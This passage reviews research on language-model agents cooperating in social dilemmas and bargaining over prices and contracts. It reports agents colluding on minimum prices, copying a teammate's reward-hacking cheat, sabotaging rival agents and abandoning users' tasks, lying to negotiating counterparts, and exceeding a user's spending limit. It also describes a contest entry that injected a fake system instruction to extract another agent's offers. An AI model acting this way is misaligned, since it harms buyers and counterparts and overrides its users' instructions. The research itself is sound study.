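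Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They tried repeated play, records of past behaviour, a mediator to which players could delegate their decisions, and contracts that required players to transfer points for certain actions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating. Contracts and mediation worked best among capable models. Cooperation through repeated play weakened sharply when partners changed. The agents often justified their choices by self-interest, which suggests that newer models can recognize when cooperation benefits them.

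### Newer models in the commons

Later versions of GovSim also changed the rules, so their results do not directly measure progress since 2024. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool that doubled each round, without talking to each other. Each agent's score included a share of what remained in the pool, which gave it an extra reason to take less. When the agents had equal status, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and even the small GPT-4o-mini kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs, while the reasoning model o4-mini did so in two.

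Borah then made one agent a "king" that moved last and could take everything left. GPT-5 now failed in every run and o3 in three of five, while GPT-4o still succeeded in all five. A group that looks cooperative when its members have equal power may fail once one member can take whatever remains.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each agent needed seven units a round to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of the communities lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. That share rose to 75% when agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The difference is suggestive but was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

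Laws did little to help once the lake could no longer feed everyone. Agents often proposed removing a member but usually voted the proposal down. The wording of the ballot could matter more than what the law would do. In a controlled test, the same removal law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the ballot showed no immediate effect.

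Prompts made a large difference in GovSim. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran it without conversation and compared two prompts. One told each agent to predict what the others would do and respond to that. The other told each agent to work out a division of the task from its own role and the shared situation. The total gain was 207 with the first prompt and 400 with the second, although the agents had the same information. A model's low score in such a game may therefore reflect how the researchers asked it to think.

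*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) extends the donor game as Vallinder and Hughes had proposed, by letting agents learn about one another through public gossip. Because this changes how reputations form, the paper does not test whether newer models would diverge as the three 2024 models did.

### Meeting unfamiliar partners

Most of these experiments used groups of identical agents. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, instead followed Melting Pot in testing agents with partners they had not met. Contestants' agents haggled over fruit, chose pubs with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show.

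In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues describe the results of a contest among 25 teams. The teams wrote the code around the language model, such as its memory and planning steps, but could not choose the model. In some scenarios, a team's agent joined a group with its own habits. In others, copies of the agent formed the majority and had to deal with a few outsiders.

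The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 was the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organizers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries also differed most from the rational agent in persuasion.

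All the entries ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model that sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. Smith and colleagues also report that several agents had scored much better on the practice scenarios, so contestants may have tuned them too closely to those. The contest shows that agents that do well with familiar partners may not do well with new ones, but its scores are weak evidence of what the larger models of 2026 can do.

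### When copies agree

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, which can help them coordinate or lead them to make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes both outcomes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents could talk to one another but all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and only 117 jobs got through.

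The same tendency helped agents raise prices. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market as sellers with identical costs and told each to maximize its own profit. Customers in such a market go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

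Anthropic calls this second case collusion too. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, since competing sellers with equal costs should also end up charging the same price. But a price floor is meant to keep the matched price above the competitive level, which harms buyers. A measure that counted only the sellers' joint surplus would record such an agreement as successful cooperation, because the buyers who pay the higher price are not players in the game. Vallinder and Hughes had warned in 2024 that agents able to develop cooperation might also collude on prices. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that cheating can also spread among programming agents. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied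 a cheat.

Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting instructions. It gave three copies of a model the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement.

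Mythos 5's agents had a high truce rate, but they were often aggressive first, locking out their rivals before making peace. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents explained their conflicting instructions, undid the damage and asked for a human to step in.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead agreed to compare the programming languages in a performance contest. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language, so it was claiming value for itself while helping to end the conflict. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had assigned, though those users had no say in the agreement.

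## Language models bargaining over prices and contracts (2025 to 2026)

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Such agents bargain on someone else's behalf, usually over a price or contract terms. Researchers can test this skill by giving each side a private scoring sheet and calculating what the final terms are worth to each. This makes value creation easier to distinguish from value claiming than it was in Diplomacy.

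### Reaching a deal and getting good terms

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe a contest they ran with 278 entrants from more than 40 countries. They modelled it on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which computer strategies played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and "nice" ones did best. Entrants wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent, tried it on practice problems such as the sale of a used lamp, and revised it. In the final round, every agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios. These were the sale of a chair, where only the price was at stake, and a rental contract and a job contract, where the two sides could also gain by trading concessions on different terms. The contest produced 180,098 negotiations. PNAS published the study in 2026.

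GPT-4.5 gave each prompt two ratings from 0 to 100, one for warmth (being friendly and attentive to the other side's needs) and one for dominance (pressing one's own needs). Across all negotiations, agents with warmer prompts claimed more value, created more value and left their counterparts more satisfied. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the contract scenarios, and their advantage in value creation disappeared. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their conversations were longer and more often ended without one.

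Warmth therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing breakdowns. If no deal means no surplus, an agent's average result is

average surplus = chance of a deal × average surplus when there is a deal

In a hypothetical example, a tough agent that takes 60% of the joint surplus but closes only 70% of its negotiations averages 42%, while a friendlier one that takes 50% and closes 90% averages 45%. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and so many counterparts walked away that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible, and it did well at both.

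The entrants wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. AI agents gave the satisfaction ratings, though these correlated moderately (0.58) with human ratings in a separate check.

The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation. MIT Sloan reports that before every negotiation, NegoMate's prompt made it analyse its role and goals, judge how much each issue mattered and set a walk-away point. Vaccaro and colleagues describe what appears to be the same prompt, which also told the agent to estimate the other side's priorities, compare strategies in a table and keep all this reasoning hidden. That agent earned the most points in the contract scenarios and had the second-highest satisfaction rating from its counterparts.

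Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", used a trick that probably wouldn't work on a person. It sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising to keep the answers private. Inject+Voss then held out for the best offer on the list. It was among the best entries at claiming value, but ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. Its success, like that of the fake administrator's command in Diplomacy, reflects a security weakness in the other agent.

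In the contest, an agent's deal rate depended partly on which opponents it faced. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, removed that source of variation with TERMS-Bench, a test in which every agent negotiates a price with the same simulated opponents. Each opponent has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance, and a fixed program controls its offers. In some episodes, no price is acceptable to both sides, so the right result is no deal.

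Thirteen agents each played the same 1,800 episodes. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much surplus they obtained, how well they inferred the opponent's situation and how reliably they followed the rules. Deal rate is therefore a poor measure of how well these models bargain. Zhang and colleagues could also rerun an episode after telling the agent the opponent's hidden traits, to find out why it had fallen short. If the agent then did much better, its weakness was in inferring those traits; otherwise, it had trouble using what it knew.

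### Against trained business students

Unlike TERMS-Bench, PieArena, the test built on business-school exercises, includes human participants. Zhu and colleagues recruited MBA students at the end of a negotiation course and compared them with 13 language models. The negotiators exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds, and neither side could see the other's scoring sheet or outside option.

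The researchers measured value creation with a negotiation over a job offer with several terms. Twenty-three pairs of students reached, on average, 87.4% of the highest possible joint surplus. Each model negotiated 20 times with a copy of itself, first without planning tools and then with two. One tracked what the other side seemed to want, and the second set goals and tactics for each round.

| Negotiators | Joint surplus without tools | Joint surplus with tools |
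|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the tools, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while several other models did significantly worse. No model did significantly worse than the students with the tools. The tools helped weaker models most and made little difference to the strongest. They also hurt some models, perhaps because they added more text to keep track of. In negotiations with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were correct 80.0% of the time without the tools and 56.8% with them.

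Misunderstandings may be less common between copies of a model than between two students, so these figures don't show how much value a model would create with a person. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 against students in two other exercises and measured how the two sides divided the surplus.

In the first exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. The main analysis covers 68 of the 89 completed sessions, chosen so that the planning tools and the opening move were evenly balanced. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the joint surplus, and it did significantly better than the students with or without the tools. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the result can't separate its skill from any advantage the buyer had in this exercise.

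The other exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, and the researchers randomly assigned the roles of recruiter and candidate. GPT-5 had the planning tools, and the students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation. In the balanced set of 40 sessions, GPT-5 took 46.2% and the students 53.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.27). That is too few sessions to rule out a modest advantage for either side, but the result suggests that GPT-5's clear lead on price did not carry over to a more complex negotiation with well-prepared people.

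Zhu and colleagues also had an AI judge look for lies in negotiations between different models. The judge didn't know which model had written which message. Without the planning tools, lie rates ranged from 11.3% for Grok 4 to 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 31.7% and GPT-5.2 at 33.9%. Lying was often more common when only a price was at stake. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50.4% in price-only negotiations and 23.3% in those with several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiating only over price leaves more room for claims the other side can't check, such as a rival quote.

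Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the surplus. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two sides' lie rates was associated with a share about 1.9 percentage points larger. A better reputation, as rated by an AI judge from the conversation, was associated with a share smaller by about the same amount. These are correlations, so they don't show that a given model would gain by lying more.

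All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody has yet reported how newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, do against PieArena's students.

### When one side has the better agent

Unlike PieArena, where payoffs were points on a scoring sheet, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

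Anthropic secretly ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. The same person, with the same belongings and instructions, could therefore have Opus in one run and Haiku in another.

People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Compared with Haiku agents trading the same item, Opus sellers got an estimated $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Both differences are substantial given the median price of $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trades. The price gaps also measure only how buyers and sellers divided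 the value of a trade, not how much value they created.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could be due to chance. The survey was small, but outside the experiment people would have no obvious way to detect the difference, because they would never see what a better agent could have got for them.

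Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had little effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Prompts made a large difference in the MIT contest, but its entrants wrote and revised detailed instructions, while Anthropic's employees mostly expressed a preference in an interview that lasted less than ten minutes.

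Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar gap in simulated retail bargaining, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the buyer's and seller's agents were equally capable. It also gives an example of an agent that ignored its user's limit, agreeing to pay $900 for an iPhone when the user hoped to spend $500.

Weak agents often made this kind of mistake in a supply-chain experiment. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a manufacturer and a retailer. The manufacturer made a product for 30 a unit, and the retailer could sell it for 60. They bargained over the order size and the total payment. Only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low, so it could try to get a better price by pretending that demand was low.

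In the core set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint surplus. But in 19.2% of their negotiations, the least capable models accepted contracts that would lose money for one side, despite instructions to reject such offers. The rate was 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the most capable ones. A simple program that checks profit before an agent signs could catch these errors.

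The agents were also slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average when fully rational players would have needed 1.25. Liang and Xu penalized delay by shrinking each side's profit every round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 0.9², or 81%, of the same deal in the first, and with a factor of 0.4 it is worth 16%. After this adjustment, the agents kept 66.2% of the maximum surplus, compared with 96.4% for rational players. Since a round between AI agents takes seconds, the real loss from their delay could be much smaller.

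More capable models did not always claim a larger share of the surplus. Replacing GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer did reduce the buyer's share, from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% as a seller, although it was among the best at creating value. The stronger agent's advantage in Project Deal may therefore not hold between models from different companies.

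The discount factors in the prompts explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split, far more than the choice of model did. Both sides knew these factors, which affected how much each would lose by waiting. Telling an agent to sound tough, as in Project Deal, doesn't change what the other side stands to lose.

### Knowing the user and knowing the other side

The agents in Liang and Xu's experiment had exact values for each contract, but an agent acting for a person has to find out what things are worth to that person. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September as a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, tested this with books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open market.

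Participants also ranked ten books, and their agents tried to predict the rankings. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books in the same order as their users did, compared with about half expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but the agents were still often wrong about what to trade for. They traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their users. When Anthropic re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

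An agent should make better deals when it knows more about its own user, but knowing more about the other side can do harm as well as good, because it shows the agent both which trades are worthwhile and how far it can push. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in three kinds of market. They told agents to maximise their own gains and gave them either rough information about the others, such as their ranking by how much they valued a good, or the exact values.

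The most striking losses came in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent named one final price. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. If the bid was at least as high as the asking price, the pair traded at the midpoint between them.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller's cost is 40. If the buyer offers 80 and the seller asks for 60, they trade at 70 and create a joint surplus of 60. But if each knows the other's value, the buyer may offer 45 and the seller may ask for 95, since each knows the other would still gain at that price. They then don't trade, and they lose the whole surplus.

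Much the same thing happened with the models.

| Model | Share of possible gains with rough information | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents' prices still ranked buyers and sellers in nearly the best order for trading, but the agents asked for too much or offered too little. They had only one chance to name a price, so they couldn't correct this by making concessions.

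When two agents could talk and exchange two kinds of resource, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that increased its own gain while reducing the total. In markets where the agent that replied to the opening message had the better chance to do this, that agent gained 11.1 percentage points and its partner lost 22.5. With ten resources, there were many more possible trades to search through, and exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models.

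Exact values could also make deals more frequent but less even. When agents bargained over a single price with a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%. Erdogan and colleagues scored how even each agreement was, giving 1 to an even split and 0.36 to a 90–10 split. GPT-5.1's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24. In a two-message negotiation, the agent that made the only offer could take nearly everything because the other could only accept or walk away.

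The researchers also gave the exact values to a mediator whose goal was to maximise total gains. The mediator produced nearly the best possible trades in the same markets where agents negotiating directly did better with rough information. The harm therefore came from how self-interested agents used the exact values, and a market's designer could avoid some of it by choosing who receives which information.

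### Can these results carry over to harder negotiations?

There is a good case that LLM agents can already match trained people on well-defined negotiation tasks. GPT-5 beat students when negotiating a price and was not clearly worse than coached students when negotiating a job offer. Its opponents were a reasonable standard, since Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators. Stronger models have since appeared.

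On a sceptical reading, these tasks leave out much of what makes negotiation hard. Most of them state in advance exactly what every outcome is worth, whereas Project Swap's agents struggled to learn even which books people wanted. Most also have only two parties, so nobody can form a coalition or take a better offer from a third party. *Magentic Marketplace*, which introduces a simulated market from Microsoft, makes a similar criticism of earlier research. Project Deal had many parties and real goods, but its traders were colleagues, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive.

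None of these experiments gave agents a lasting reputation. PieArena's models gained slightly when they lied more than their opponents, but they never faced a partner that remembered earlier negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their contest included only one-off negotiations, and suggest that warmth might matter more, or differently, between agents that meet again. These experiments did not measure whether an agent's tactics would lose a company its next contract with a regular supplier.
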